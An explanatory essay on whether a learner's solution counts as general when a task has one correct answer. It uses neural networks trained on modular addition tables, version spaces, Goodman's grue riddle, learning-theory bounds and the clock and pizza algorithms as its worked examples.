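# Is generalisation relative? Whether a solution can be called general when only one correct answer exists

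## What does it mean to say that a learner or a solution generalises?

In machine learning and psychology, a learner generalises when it applies what it has learned from the cases it has seen to new ones. Griffiths, in *Bayesian models as tools for exploring inductive biases*, describes generalisation as reasoning from the properties of observed things to those of things not yet observed. People also call a rule or a formula general when it works in many cases, no matter who found it or how. The two uses usually agree, because a learner that handles new cases has usually found a rule that works in many of them, but they can differ when a problem has only one correct answer.

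A much-studied example is addition modulo a number, or clock arithmetic. Modulo 7, the numbers run from 0 to 6 and then start again, so 2 + 4 is 6 but 5 + 4 is 2. For the modulus 97, the sums make a table of 97 rows and 97 columns, with 9,409 cells that each hold a number from 0 to 96. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a small neural network on a random part of tables of this kind and tested it on the remaining cells, which they compared to solving a Sudoku puzzle. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so it could learn about 12 or 85 only from the equations that contained them. For many of the operations they tried, including addition, the network eventually filled in the missing cells correctly, sometimes long after it had fitted its training cells. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) repeats the experiment on the addition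 table, with half the cells for training, and finds the same delayed success.

The addition table has exactly one correct completion. Is the network's solution to it general?

One answer, labelled the relative view here for convenience, is that the solution is general only if the network could have settled on another way of filling the table that agreed with every training cell but got some of the hidden ones wrong. If no such alternative was open to the network, its construction already fixed the hidden cells and it had nothing to generalise. On a second view, labelled the breadth view, the solution is general because it gives the right sum in all 9,409 cells, regardless of what else the network might have settled on. Neither view seems to have a canonical statement, and anyone arguing for either has to reconstruct much of the case from writers who were addressing other questions.

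### The vocabulary, applied to the table

The *training data* are the cells, with their answers, that the experimenters give to the network, and their number varies between experiments. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) uses 1,882 cells of the addition table for training and holds out the other 7,527. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes splitting the full table into a training set and a separate test set as a widely used method. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, reports that if the training set is too small a share of the table, the network fails on the hidden cells however long it trains.

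The *target function* is the rule that gives the correct output for every input, here the rule that takes x and y to x + y modulo 97. A *hypothesis* is a candidate rule that the learner may settle on, which in this setting is one completely filled-in table, right or wrong. A hypothesis in this sense does not include the mechanism that produces the answers, so a network that calculates the sums and a network that stores all 9,409 answers embody the same hypothesis, since their tables agree in every cell.

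The *hypothesis class* is the set of all rules that a learner can represent. As Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, a neural network's class contains every function that some setting of its connection weights would produce. Gromov counts p to the power p² ways of filling a table with p rows and p columns. For p = 97, this number has 18,694 digits, and a particular network may be able to represent all of these tables or only some. A learner that could represent only rules of the form ax + by + c modulo 97 would have a much smaller class of 912,673 hypotheses, including addition (a = 1, b = 1, c = 0). In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) compare class sizes in the same way for functions of a single number modulo 19, where there are 361 straight-line rules and 130,321 rules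 built from powers up to the cube. They also prove, by counting, how many rules of any kind agree with a given set of observations.

When several hypotheses fit the training data, a learner's *inductive bias* leads it to choose one of them. Gordon and desJardins quote Tom Mitchell's older definition of bias as any basis for choosing between generalisations other than their consistency with the examples, then widen it to include consistency. The narrower sense is the useful one here. Sterkenburg and colleagues, also following Mitchell, distinguish a bias that restricts the class of hypotheses from one that ranks its members. A learner confined to ax + by + c has the most severe kind of restriction. A network trained with weight decay, a penalty that keeps its connection weights small, has a preference, since it could represent other tables but tends towards some more than others. Power and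 colleagues found that weight decay more than halved the data their network needed, compared with most other adjustments to training, though they measured this on the table for composing permutations of five objects and not on addition.

The *generalisation gap* needs a little notation. Write L_S(h) for the share of the training sample S that hypothesis h gets wrong, and L_D(h) for the probability that h gets a randomly picked case wrong, where D is the source (the "distribution") that supplies the cases. The gap is the distance between the two:

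gap = | L_D(h) − L_S(h) |

In most problems nobody knows D, and researchers can only estimate L_D(h) from fresh data. The addition table is an exception. *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer* (2025) points out that datasets of this type are a finite and complete set of input-output combinations, whereas an ordinary dataset is a sample from a distribution that is often unknown. If every cell is equally likely, L_D(h) is the number of wrong cells divided by 9,409. Papers on these tables usually report the error on the hidden cells alone, but L_D(h) also covers the training cells. For a network that has only memorised its training cells, the hidden-cell error is therefore higher than L_D(h).

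Inputs are *out-of-distribution* (OOD) when they come from a different source or range than the training data. The hidden cells in the experiments above are not OOD, because they were chosen at random. An OOD version of the task would hold back a corner of the table, such as the 2,304 cells (about a quarter of the total) in which both numbers are 49 or more. A network trained on a random half of the remaining cells could get every cell outside the corner right, with a gap of zero, and still fail throughout the corner. *Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus* (2026) examines a similar shift in a harder version of the task, where the network adds up a long list of numbers. One recent method trains on lists with more zeros than random lists have, and the paper considers what happens on lists with no zeros. The paper also calls the resulting shortfall a generalisation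 gap, though in the stricter sense the term applies only to data from a single source.

### An act, a property and a quantity

Definitions of "generalise" in the machine-learning literature differ even on what generalises. In his lecture slides *Machine Learning*, Tang (2026) says that a function or program generalises to data within a distribution if its expected error there is low. *Preventing overfitting in deep learning using differential privacy* (2026) gives what it calls the traditional definition, in which a learning algorithm generalises if it returns a hypothesis whose training error is close to its true error. So "generalise" can mean that a solution covers many cases, or that the gap between training error and true error is small. Griffiths's definition fits neither, since it describes something a learner does, which is to go from seen cases to unseen ones. The addition table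 shows how a system can meet one of these definitions but not the others.

A network that outputs 0 for every input is right in only 97 cells, one in each row, so it is wrong about 99% of the time on both its training cells and the whole table. Because the gap between the two errors is close to zero, the procedure that produced the network generalises by the traditional definition, but the network itself does not come near generalising by Tang's. Sterkenburg and colleagues make the general point that the gap does not measure how good the two errors are in absolute terms. A network that generalises by Tang's definition cannot have a large gap as long as both errors concern the same source, because, as Tang notes, a function with a low expected error must do well on both the training set and the test set.

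Memorising also separates the descriptions. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) is a philosophical study of a network trained on 60% of the table for the modulus 113. It contrasts a network that has internalised the rule with one that holds a distributed lookup table, which stores enough information to label the training pairs but contains no general rule. The difference shows once the experimenters withhold much of the table. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a small example with the modulus 7, in which a lookup table with three stored sums has no coherent answer for the unseen pair (2, 4), while the rule gives 6.

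A learner can be right in many cases by memorising alone. Power and colleagues could not get their network to generalise on the operation x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, even with up to 95% of the data for training, and concluded that it had effectively just memorised the training set. A network that memorises 95% of the operation's table is right in at least that much of it, so it has considerable breadth without having extended what it learned to any unseen cell.

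Gromov gives a purer case of breadth without learning, a two-layer network whose weights he set by formula, with no training. Each hidden unit adds a cosine wave in the first number to a cosine wave in the second and squares the result, which produces, among other terms, a wave in the sum of the two numbers. The formula sets the offsets so that, across all the hidden units, the waves in the sum reinforce one another at the correct output while the other terms nearly cancel. With enough hidden units, the network gets the whole table right. It had no training cells, so it has no training error and, strictly speaking, no generalisation gap. Gromov also shows that gradient descent, the standard training procedure, arrives at a very similar solution from examples, so two networks can be almost the same even though only one of them learned.

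The act can also occur with little breadth. A learner might store its training cells and also treat the order of the two numbers as irrelevant. If it has stored 3 + 5, it can fill in 5 + 3. This is a real step from seen to unseen, and it is not far-fetched. Power and colleagues observed that symmetric operations tended to need less data, and suggested that a transformer, the type of network they used, can easily ignore the order of its inputs. With 1,882 training cells, the learner can fill in about a fifth of the hidden cells this way, and it guesses the rest.

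The figures below assume that any trained system was trained on those 1,882 cells, and that a system guesses at random wherever it has no answer. The figures in all but the first and last rows are calculated for hypothetical systems.

| System | Goes from seen to unseen cells? | Share of the whole table right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network that fills in every blank | Yes | 100% | 0 |
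| Learner that stores cells and swaps the order | Yes, in some cells | about 37% | about 63 points |
| Lookup table of the training cells | No | about 21% | about 79 points |
| Network that always outputs 0 | No | about 1% | about 0 |
| Weights written by formula (Gromov) | No | 100%, if wide enough | none to measure |

The closest published match to this division is in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024), which distinguishes three senses of generalisation: the process of constructing concepts and rules, the product that results (a concept, rule or model), and the operator, which is the application of that product to new data. The process is close to what a learner does, except that it can start from an existing model as well as from examples. The scheme has no separate category for how widely a solution works. A rule counts as a product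 whether it works widely or hardly at all, and its breadth becomes apparent only when someone applies it.

In *Two Definitions of Generalization*, a set of research notes, Gooen distinguishes between forming a general concept from what particular instances have in common and simply pointing to a set of things. His example is a programmer who wants to make a function more general. The programmer can remove the details that distinguish one case from another, or keep them all and add what Gooen calls a "big switch statement", a list of separate instructions for separate cases. A switch statement with 9,409 branches would do the addition table correctly. It would be general in the sense of pointing to a large set, but it would involve no abstraction.

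Psychologists also distinguish kinds of generalisation by how far the new cases lie from the old. Thalmann and Schulz (2025) define generalisation broadly, as the use of acquired knowledge in responding to objects not observed before, and then distinguish generalisation within a known feature space from out-of-category generalisation. Someone who has learned how the severity of symptoms depends on the dose of a poison, and who then judges a new dose, stays within a known feature space. Seven-month-old infants who learn a pattern such as ABA from some syllables, and recognise it in syllables they have never heard, go beyond the known feature space. This distinction differs from the one machine learning makes between in-distribution and out-of-distribution cases. Thalmann and Schulz count a dose outside the observed range as within the known feature space. By the same reasoning, the held-back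 corner of the addition table would also be within it, since the network has met every symbol in the corner, although the corner is out-of-distribution for any network trained on the rest of the table.

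## Why would generalising require alternatives?

The case for the relative view starts from the fact that the cases a learner has seen do not logically settle the cases it has not seen. From there, a defender could assemble the full argument out of work on induction and machine learning, in four steps:

1. The training data leave several rules open. Each of them fits every case seen so far, but they disagree about some unseen cases.
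2. The learner settles on one of these rules.
3. To say that the learner generalised is to credit it with settling on a rule that is right about the unseen cases.
4. If only one rule was open, the learner had no choice to make, so there is nothing to credit and it did not generalise.

The claim that data fit more than one rule has strong support. The conclusion that generalising requires alternatives also depends on the claim that calling something "generalised" gives it credit, which is much less clear.

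### How many rules fit the data?

Ebtekar and colleagues answer this by counting. Suppose a task has n possible inputs and k possible outputs, and the learner has seen the correct output for m of the inputs. Each of the other n − m inputs could still have any of the k outputs, so the number of functions that fit the observations is

k^(n − m)

The functions that fit the training data also split evenly among the possible outputs at any unseen input, with exactly k^(n − m − 1) of them giving each output. In the addition table modulo 97, with 1,882 of the 9,409 cells used for training, 97^7,527 completions fit. At any hidden cell, one in 97 of these completions has the right sum, and each wrong answer also appears in one in 97.

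The paper works through a smaller case, with functions that take and return numbers from 0 to 18, in arithmetic modulo 19. The learner observes that 4 goes to 4, 8 goes to 8 and 11 goes to 11. There are 19^16 functions (about 288 quintillion) that fit these observations. For each number from 0 to 18, 19^15 of those functions (about 15 quintillion) send 0 to that number. Most people would still guess that 0 goes to 0, on the theory that the function returns its input.

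A learner that can represent only some of these functions has fewer to choose from. Suppose it is limited to cubics, meaning polynomials with no power higher than x³. Ebtekar and colleagues offer x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) as a rival to plain x. The product of the three brackets is zero at 4, 8 and 11, so the rival fits the data, but it sends 0 to 9. Multiplying the product by a constant c gives a whole family of rivals:

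f(x) = x + c(x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) (mod 19)

No other cubic fits, because the difference between two cubics that fit is zero at all three observed inputs and must therefore be a constant multiple of the same product. The constant c can take 19 values, so 19 cubics fit. At 0 the product is (−4)(−8)(−11) = −352, which is 9 modulo 19, so f(0) = 9c. As c runs from 0 to 18, the answer at 0 goes 0, 9, 18, 8 and so on, taking every value exactly once. Restricting the function to cubics therefore removes nearly all the alternatives but doesn't narrow the possible answers at 0.

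Restricting the candidates to straight lines, a₁x + a₀, removes the uncertainty. Two of the observations determine the line and the remaining one lies on it, so only f(x) = x fits.

| What the learner can represent | Number of rules | Rules that fit | Possible answers at 0 | Choice left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All functions | 19^19 | 19^16 | all 19, equally often | about 68 bits |
| Cubics | 130,321 | 19 | all 19, once each | about 4.2 bits |
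| Straight lines | 361 | 1 | 0 | 0 bits |
| x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀ | 361 | 1 | 9 | 0 bits |

The last column is the base-2 logarithm of the number of rules that fit, which is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed to single one out. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) uses the same measure for what it calls a diagnostic example, which fits exactly one of m hypotheses and so supplies log m bits of information. For the cubics, the value at any of the 16 unseen inputs would be diagnostic, because it determines c and therefore the whole function. For a learner open to all functions, the same observation also removes 4.2 bits, but about 64 remain and the other 15 inputs are as uncertain as before.

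This measure assumes that every rule that fits is equally likely. A learner that gave plain x a probability of 90% and split the other 10% equally among the 18 other cubics would have about 0.9 bits of uncertainty instead of 4.2. The figures in the table therefore describe the uncertainty that the data and the hypothesis class leave before any preference among the rules is applied.

### Grue emeralds and the need for bias

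Philosophers had described the problem long before. Nelson Goodman, in *The New Riddle of Induction* (1955), supposes that every emerald examined before some time t is green. He introduces the word "grue", which applies to things examined before t if they are green and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the observations fit "all emeralds are grue" just as well as "all emeralds are green". But a grue emerald first examined after t would be blue. Goodman adds that, with a suitable choice of word, the same observations would equally support any prediction about other emeralds. This is the same even split as in the counting result, except that here the hypotheses can't be counted.

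Goodman argues that "grue" seems more artificial than "green" only because of the words we start with. The definition of "grue" mentions a time, but so would the definition of "green" for someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", where "bleen" means blue if examined before t and green otherwise. That person would have to define "green" as grue if examined before t and bleen otherwise. Ebtekar and colleagues construct a similar symmetry with the bottom two rows of the table. The class x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀ is the same size as the class of straight lines, and it too contains exactly one rule that fits the three observations, which sends 0 to 9. Building this class after seeing the data looks like cheating, but nothing formal separates it from the class of straight lines once we set aside our intuitive preference for straight lines. Whichever class contains the true function will do well, and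 the other will do badly on most samples.

A learner open to everything also lacks what Goodman calls "confirmation", in which one instance makes other instances more credible. When one piece of copper conducts electricity, for example, people expect the next piece to conduct it too. In contrast, he imagines a statement that joins three unrelated claims, about a prime number, the far side of the moon and the day of Elizabeth I's coronation. Checking one claim reduces what remains undetermined, but it doesn't make the others more credible. For a learner open to all functions modulo 19, the full function is like this statement, because each observed value settles one input and has no bearing on the rest.

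Tom Mitchell argued in his 1980 report *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* that a learner cannot go beyond its examples without a bias. Ebtekar and colleagues show what happens without one in Bayesian and frequentist statistics. A Bayesian, who assigns probabilities to hypotheses and updates them on evidence, could start by treating all functions as equally likely. After any number of observations, each of the k possible answers at an unseen input would still have probability 1/k. A frequentist could instead pick random functions that fit the examples until one passes a test on held-out inputs. Modulo 19, with five held-out inputs, about one pick in 2.5 million would pass, and it would still be no better than chance on the other 11 unseen inputs.

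Neither Goodman's argument nor the counting result fully supports the relative view, because neither supplies alternatives that the learner could have adopted. Goodman asked which hypotheses observations confirm, and he did not argue that a person generalises only by passing over a rival they might have adopted. His alternatives need only be logically possible. Nobody is tempted to expect grue emeralds, and Goodman grants that people get along well enough in daily life without a theory that excludes them.

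### Does the learner's choice deserve the credit?

A learner can "settle on" a rule without deliberating. Ebtekar and colleagues describe a toy version of evolution in which each creature's genes fix one function modulo 19. Each day, all the creatures receive the same input, and only those that return it unchanged survive. After tests on 4, 8 and 11, the surviving creatures all fit the data, although no creature has chosen anything. If the first population was an even mixture of all functions, only one survivor in 19 passes a test on a new input, but if it contained only straight lines, every survivor passes. The selection works the same way in both populations, so the difference comes from the bias in the starting mixture.

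A learner therefore can't be credited with generalising just because it settled on a rule. If it picks one of the 19 fitting cubics at random, it will pick plain x about 5% of the time and will then be right everywhere. Most people would call it lucky, even though it had alternatives and settled on the correct rule. To exclude such cases, a defender of the relative view has to say that the learner's bias must lead it to the right rule with some reliability. Having alternatives would then be necessary for generalising but not sufficient.

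Experiments suggest that how a learner chooses between rules that fit its examples can greatly affect how well it generalises. *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (Bennett, 2024) reports earlier experiments that compared choosing the rule with the shortest description to choosing the "weakest" rule, the one that ruled out the fewest possibilities. Choosing the weakest rule improved the rate of generalisation by 110% to 500%. Because the learners had the same data and the same options, the difference seems to come from how they chose.

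Statistical learning theory, the standard mathematical theory of when learning works, explains many successes without any such credit. As Sterkenburg and colleagues set it out, the classical theory concentrates on the hypothesis class and leaves aside how the learner breaks ties between rules that do equally well on the data. If the class H is simple enough and the training sample S is large enough, then with high probability the error on the sample is close to the true error for every rule in the class at once:

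| L_S(h) − L_D(h) | ≤ ε for all h in H

Every rule in the class that fits the sample perfectly has L_S(h) = 0, so by the inequality its true error L_D(h) is at most ε. It therefore makes hardly any difference which of these rules the learner picks. The learner has alternatives, but its success does not depend on having avoided them. This is awkward for the relative view, whose defenders must either credit the learner for a choice that could hardly have gone wrong, or say that a central example of successful learning is barely generalising at all.

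The relative view fits large neural networks better. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that the classes of functions these networks can represent are so large that the classical guarantees become empty, yet networks that fit their training data perfectly often do well on new data. Since the guarantee no longer covers every rule that fits, the explanation has to involve which rule the training procedure finds. Many researchers say that training prefers simple rules. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that no theorem connects the proposed kinds of simplicity with good generalisation, but this objection is about why the preference works, and they do not dispute that one is needed. How the network comes to one rule instead of another therefore explains its success, as we would expect on the relative view.

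### What if only one rule was left?

The last step of the argument is that a learner with only one rule open to it does not generalise. Wolpert's *A Mathematical Theory of Generalization* gives some support for this. It describes a database that returns fixed responses to fixed questions, then adds an algorithm that deduces further responses from the stored ones. Deduction lets the system answer more questions, but not all possible questions. To answer the rest, the system has to generalise, which Wolpert defines as making a good guess about an input outside the learning set on the basis of that set alone. If deduction and generalisation are separate in this way, a learner limited to straight lines seems to be deducing, because the observations at 4 and 8 entail that 0 goes to 0 once the rule is known to be a line.

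But Wolpert does not make alternatives a condition of generalising. He investigates whether reasonable criteria could determine a unique generalisation for each learning set. One of his criteria is that a system taught part of its learning set should correctly guess the rest, and he reports that no set of criteria including this one can guarantee a unique generalisation. Looking for such criteria would make little sense if a system with a unique answer no longer counted as generalising.

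Textbook usage also counts against the last step. *The Bias Involved in Version-Space Learning*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, discusses a learner that tracks its version space, the set of hypotheses in its class that fit all the data so far. In the example, the learner predicts whether someone will read an article. After seeing only 5 of the 16 possible combinations of features, it can already predict that the person will not read a certain new kind of article. The textbook attributes this to the restriction on which hypotheses the learner may consider, and treats it as generalising beyond the training data. It does not discuss whether the learner could have settled on a different prediction.

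A defender of the relative view could count the alternatives the learner had before it saw any data. The learner limited to straight lines began with 361 rules, and the observations eliminated 360 of them. Other data would have led it to another line, so it did learn something. This response accommodates the textbook case, but it weakens the relative view. The original claim required an alternative that fitted *all* the training data. The weaker claim requires only that the learner had alternatives at the outset, so it rules out only learners whose class has a single member.

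Someone who keeps the stronger claim has to explain why a strict preference is better than a strict restriction. Suppose a learner can represent every cubic but always adopts the lowest-degree polynomial that fits. Given the three observations, it will choose x, as will the learner limited to straight lines. On the strong version of the relative view, only the cubic learner generalised, because its class contained 18 other fitting rules, even though neither learner would have answered differently with the data it had.

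The two learners do differ in what they would do with more data. If a fourth observation shows that 0 goes to 9, the cubic learner moves to x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), while the straight-line learner has no rule that fits. The cubic learner's alternatives therefore let it recover from a wrong first guess. That may be a good reason to value alternatives, but it does not show that the cubic learner generalised when it went from three observations to the value at 0, and that the straight-line learner did something else when it took the identical step.

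Another possible reply places the choice earlier, in whatever gave the learner its class. Evolution or a designer might have settled on straight lines instead of x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀, and the credit could go there. Ebtekar and colleagues prove a result that applies to this reply too. Suppose that someone has fully solved a series of past learning problems and wants to use them to predict the function in the next one. Every possible function is still the next one in an equal share of the sequences that fit the past, so experience cannot justify a class without some further bias about how problems resemble one another. Each time the defender moves the credit back, there is another choice behind it. (Ebtekar and colleagues end their own regress by favouring rules that are easy to reach from the information a learner already has, its "information vantage point".)

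### A formal definition that involves selection

The closest formal relative of the argument is in Bennett's work. For Bennett, a task consists of a set of inputs and the outputs that count as correct for them. A task α is a child of a larger task ω if its inputs are some of ω's inputs and its correct outputs are all among ω's. A policy is a constraint on which outputs the system may give, and it is correct for a task if, given the inputs, it allows exactly the correct outputs. Writing Π_α for the set of policies correct for α, the system learns ω from α when it selects a policy π, using some ranking of the members of Π_α, such that

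π ∈ Π_α and π ∈ Π_ω

Bennett describes this as generalising from a child to its parent, where the child is a collection of examples. In the modulo 19 example, the child is the three observed pairs and the parent is the full set of 19. The system generalises if it selects, from the policies that are correct for the three pairs, one that is correct for all 19. *Why Is Anything Conscious?* (Bennett, Welsh and Ciaunica, 2024) applies the same scheme to living organisms, with an organism's history of survival as the child task. Bennett, Welsh and Ciaunica note that the policies compatible with that history will not all constrain the organism in the same way when it meets something new.

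This definition makes selection part of generalising, as the relative view does, but it does not require that there be anything else to select. If Π_α contains one policy and that policy is also correct for ω, it ranks highest by default and the definition is satisfied. To obtain the relative view, one would have to add a further condition:

some policy in Π_α is not in Π_ω

This condition means that the system must have been able to go wrong, and Bennett does not impose it. The formalism also applies "generalises" to a policy by itself. A policy generalises to a task if it is correct for that task, no matter how anyone arrived at it. That use is much closer to the breadth view.

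Another of Bennett's ideas is more helpful to the relative view. Any system with enough data and memory can eventually get everything right by storing every outcome, so Bennett measures the ability to generalise by how little data a system needs. This suggests that credit for generalising could come in degrees. After one observation modulo 19, 6,859 cubics still fit, which leaves 12.7 bits of uncertainty. After three observations 4.2 bits remain, and after a fourth there are none. A learner that settles on plain x after one observation would therefore get more credit than one that waits for three, and a learner that has seen all 19 values has nothing left to generalise to. A graded version of the relative view would also avoid a sharp distinction between the cubic learner and the straight-line learner, although it would still give the straight-line learner no credit for its answer at 0.

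### Calling a rule general without naming a rival

One objection to the whole argument is that people often call rules general without thinking of any alternative. The formula for the area of a triangle is general because it works for every triangle, and nobody first checks whether its discoverer might have settled on a different one. Technical usage can be similar. *GEAR* (2025), a framework for evaluating how well systems infer hypotheses from observations, counts one hypothesis as more general than another if it yields predictions for a broader set of unseen cases. In its example, 1, 10 and 100 all go to 1. A lookup table of the three pairs fits these observations but predicts nothing new. Reversing the digits also fits, and applies to every whole number from 0 upwards. "Divide the number by itself" applies to every real number except 0, and "always answer 1" applies to 0 as well. *GEAR*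 ranks these rules in that order, from least to most general. The comparison includes several hypotheses, but "always answer 1" ranks above "divide by itself" only because it also covers 0, and the two never give conflicting answers. Whether a learner could have adopted either rule does not affect the ranking.

The best reply for the relative view is that its argument is about the verb "generalise", while the objection is about the adjective "general". A formula can be general without anyone having done anything. But saying that a learner generalised describes how it got from the cases it had seen to those it had not, so it makes sense to ask what else it might have done. The noun "generalisation" is no guide to the verb either, since Goodman calls "all men now in this room are third sons" a generalisation of the evidence that one of them is, although he thinks that evidence gives no reason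 to believe it.

The reply works, but it narrows the relative view. That view originally held that the network's solution to the addition table is *general* only if the network could have settled on another. If "general" describes the solution's breadth, defenders must drop that claim and argue only about whether the network *generalised* in reaching the solution. They can still say that the network whose weights Gromov wrote by formula never generalised, but they must accept that its solution is as general as the one a trained network finds.

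## When is there only one correct answer?

On the relative view, whether the network that learned modular addition generalised depends on whether it had an alternative. Every sum has only one correct answer, but that doesn't settle the question. People use "only one correct answer" for at least five different situations, and only some of them leave a learner without alternatives.

The table shows what each view implies about all five. It uses the strong version of the relative view, under which an alternative must fit all the training data.

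| What is meant by "only one correct answer" | Relative view: did the learner generalise? | Breadth view: is the solution general? |
|---|---|---|
| The task has one target function, but many rules fit the data | Yes, if it could have adopted a wrong rule and reliably avoided doing so | Yes, as far as it matches the target |
| Only one rule in the learner's class fits the data | No | Only if that rule is right |
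| Many rules fit, but people find only one natural | Yes, on the same terms as in the first row | Only if the learned rule is right |
| Several algorithms compute the same function | The choice of algorithm makes no difference | All are equally general |
| Training covered every input | No | Yes, even if it is a lookup table |

### One target, many rules that fit

The target function determines the correct answer for every cell of the addition table, but a network trained on only some of the cells could fill in the rest wrongly in a vast number of ways and still fit its training data. Similarly, each question in a multiple-choice exam has one correct answer, but candidates can still pick a wrong one.

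Having only one correct answer makes the alternatives matter more. When two completions agree on the training cells but disagree on a hidden one, at most one of them can be right about that cell. By contrast, if the learner received a number from 0 to 95 and could return any larger number up to 96, "add 1" and "always answer 96" would both pass every check, in training and afterwards. A learner choosing between those two rules could not go wrong, so it would deserve no credit for its choice.

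Networks can also learn wrong completions of the addition table in practice. In the runs where Power and colleagues saw delayed success, the network's table matched all the training data during the delay but was wrong elsewhere. Further training then produced the correct table.

So on the relative view, we can say that the network has generalised if its training leads to the correct table reliably rather than by luck. Someone who objects that addition has only one right answer is confusing the number of correct rules with the number of rules the learner could have adopted.

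### One rule left in the class

A learner does lack alternatives when its hypothesis class contains only one rule that fits, or in other words when its version space has shrunk to a single member. For a class H, the version space is

VS = { h ∈ H : h(x) = y for every training pair (x, y) }

Each observation removes the hypotheses that conflict with it. For the straight lines modulo 19, the version space shrinks from 361 rules to 19 after one observation and to 1 after two, while the cubics still have 361 rules left after two. If some hypotheses are more general than others, the learner can keep track of only the most specific and the most general ones that fit, since everything in between fits too. The method works badly with noisy data because a single mislabelled example can eliminate the true rule, and two contradictory examples eliminate every rule.

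The rules in a version space can also all give the same answer for one input but different answers for others. Suppose a learner can represent only tables in which the order of the two numbers makes no difference. Once it has seen the answer to 3 + 5, every table left in its version space gives that answer for 5 + 3, but a vast number of tables remain, and they differ in other cells. To decide whether the learner generalises when it fills in 5 + 3, defenders of the relative view have to say whether generalisation requires an alternative rule or an alternative answer to the case at hand.

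In the extreme case, the learner's class contains only one rule from the start. Even on the weaker version of the relative view, such a learner does not generalise, because the data can only agree with its rule or contradict it.

Statistical learning theory gives this learner the best marks on one measure. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, if someone fixes a rule in advance and then draws m independent cases, the probability that the rule's gap exceeds ε is at most 2e^(−2mε²). With |H| rules, the probability that at least one of them has so large a gap is at most |H| times as great. Setting this total equal to δ and solving for ε gives a bound that holds for every rule in the class at once, with probability at least 1 − δ:

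gap ≤ √( (ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / (2m) )

A similar argument covers a rule that makes no mistakes on the sample. Its true error is then at most (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / m, again with probability at least 1 − δ. For 100 cases and δ = 0.05, the two bounds are:

| Rules in the class | A class of that size | Largest gap | Largest true error, if the rule fits all 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one fixed rule | 0.14 | 0.03 |
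| 361 | straight lines modulo 19 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| 130,321 | cubics modulo 19 | 0.28 | 0.15 |

These figures take only the class sizes from the modulo 19 case. A hundred random draws from 19 inputs would usually include all 19, so the bounds are useful only when there are far more inputs than draws. For a network that can represent every table modulo 97, the first formula bounds the gap at about 3.4 with 1,882 cells, which guarantees nothing because a gap cannot exceed 1.

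A class with only one rule has the best guarantee on the gap between training error and test error, but that rule can still be wrong. It might be "always answer 0", which gets nearly every cell of the addition table wrong. The gap is still small because the rule did not depend on the training data, so its error on the training cells is a fair estimate of its error on the other cells.

For the same reason, a good fit is stronger evidence when the learner had only one rule to choose from. If the single rule gets all 100 cases right, its true error is probably below 3%. If the learner searched through 130,321 rules to find one that fits, we can only say that its error is probably below 15%, because having more rules to choose from makes it easier to fit the data.

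The one-member learner generalises better than any other by the traditional definition, but does not generalise at all on the relative view. On the breadth view, the answer depends on what the rule is.

### One answer that seems natural

Most people asked to continue the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 will say 32, but another familiar rule gives 31. It counts the regions inside a circle when straight lines join every pair of n points on the circle and no three lines cross at the same spot. One point gives 1 region, and two to six points give 2, 4, 8, 16 and 31. The number of regions is 1 + n(n − 1)/2 + n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24, which matches doubling only for the first five terms.

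On the breadth view, how natural a continuation feels makes no difference. Doubling is right for every term if the task is to double, but wrong from the sixth term onwards if the task is to count regions. On the relative view, whether a solution is general depends on which rules the learner could have adopted. A learner that can represent both formulas had an alternative, even if no observer could think of one.

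A defender of the relative view might exclude oddities like Goodman's "grue" by counting only the alternatives that people find natural, but the verdict on a learner would then depend on what the spectator knows. A spectator who learns about the circle problem gains an alternative that another spectator lacks, and this changes the verdict even though the learner is the same.

People's sense of what is natural may also be a poor guide to what is natural for a network. In the addition experiments, the network starts without even the information that 85 comes just before 86, and it has to find a useful arrangement of its symbols during training.

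### One function, several algorithms

Many of these networks find a circular arrangement. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls this a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, but researchers disagree about how the networks use the circle to add.

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on addition modulo 59 and concluded that the transformers used at least two different algorithms. Both algorithms place the number a at the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/59 and the whole number k sets how far apart consecutive numbers lie on the circle.

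In the "clock" algorithm, which Zhong and colleagues credit to earlier work by Nanda and others, the network adds the two angles, as someone does who works out that a three-hour meeting starting at 10 will end at 1. It can do this with the identity

cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

and the matching one for the sine. It then gives each possible answer c a score of cos w(a + b − c), which is highest when c is the correct sum. The identity requires the network to multiply quantities that depend on a by quantities that depend on b. A transformer can do this with its attention mechanism, which controls how much weight each part of the input receives.

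In the "pizza" algorithm, the network takes the midpoint between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle. On an ordinary clock face, 1 + 3, 12 + 4 and 6 + 10 all come to 4, and their midpoints all lie on the line from 2 to 8. Each possible sum has a line of its own, so the network can find the answer by working out which slice of the pizza the midpoint is in. It needs absolute values for this but no multiplication. The score for an answer c is roughly

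|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos w(a + b − c)

The first factor shrinks as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 have different sums, but both midpoints fall at the centre, where the slices meet. A network can compensate by using several circles with different values of k, so that numbers opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues cut one pizza network down to a single circle, it got 32.8% of the sums right. With three circles it got 91.4%, while a clock network cut down to three circles still got 100%.

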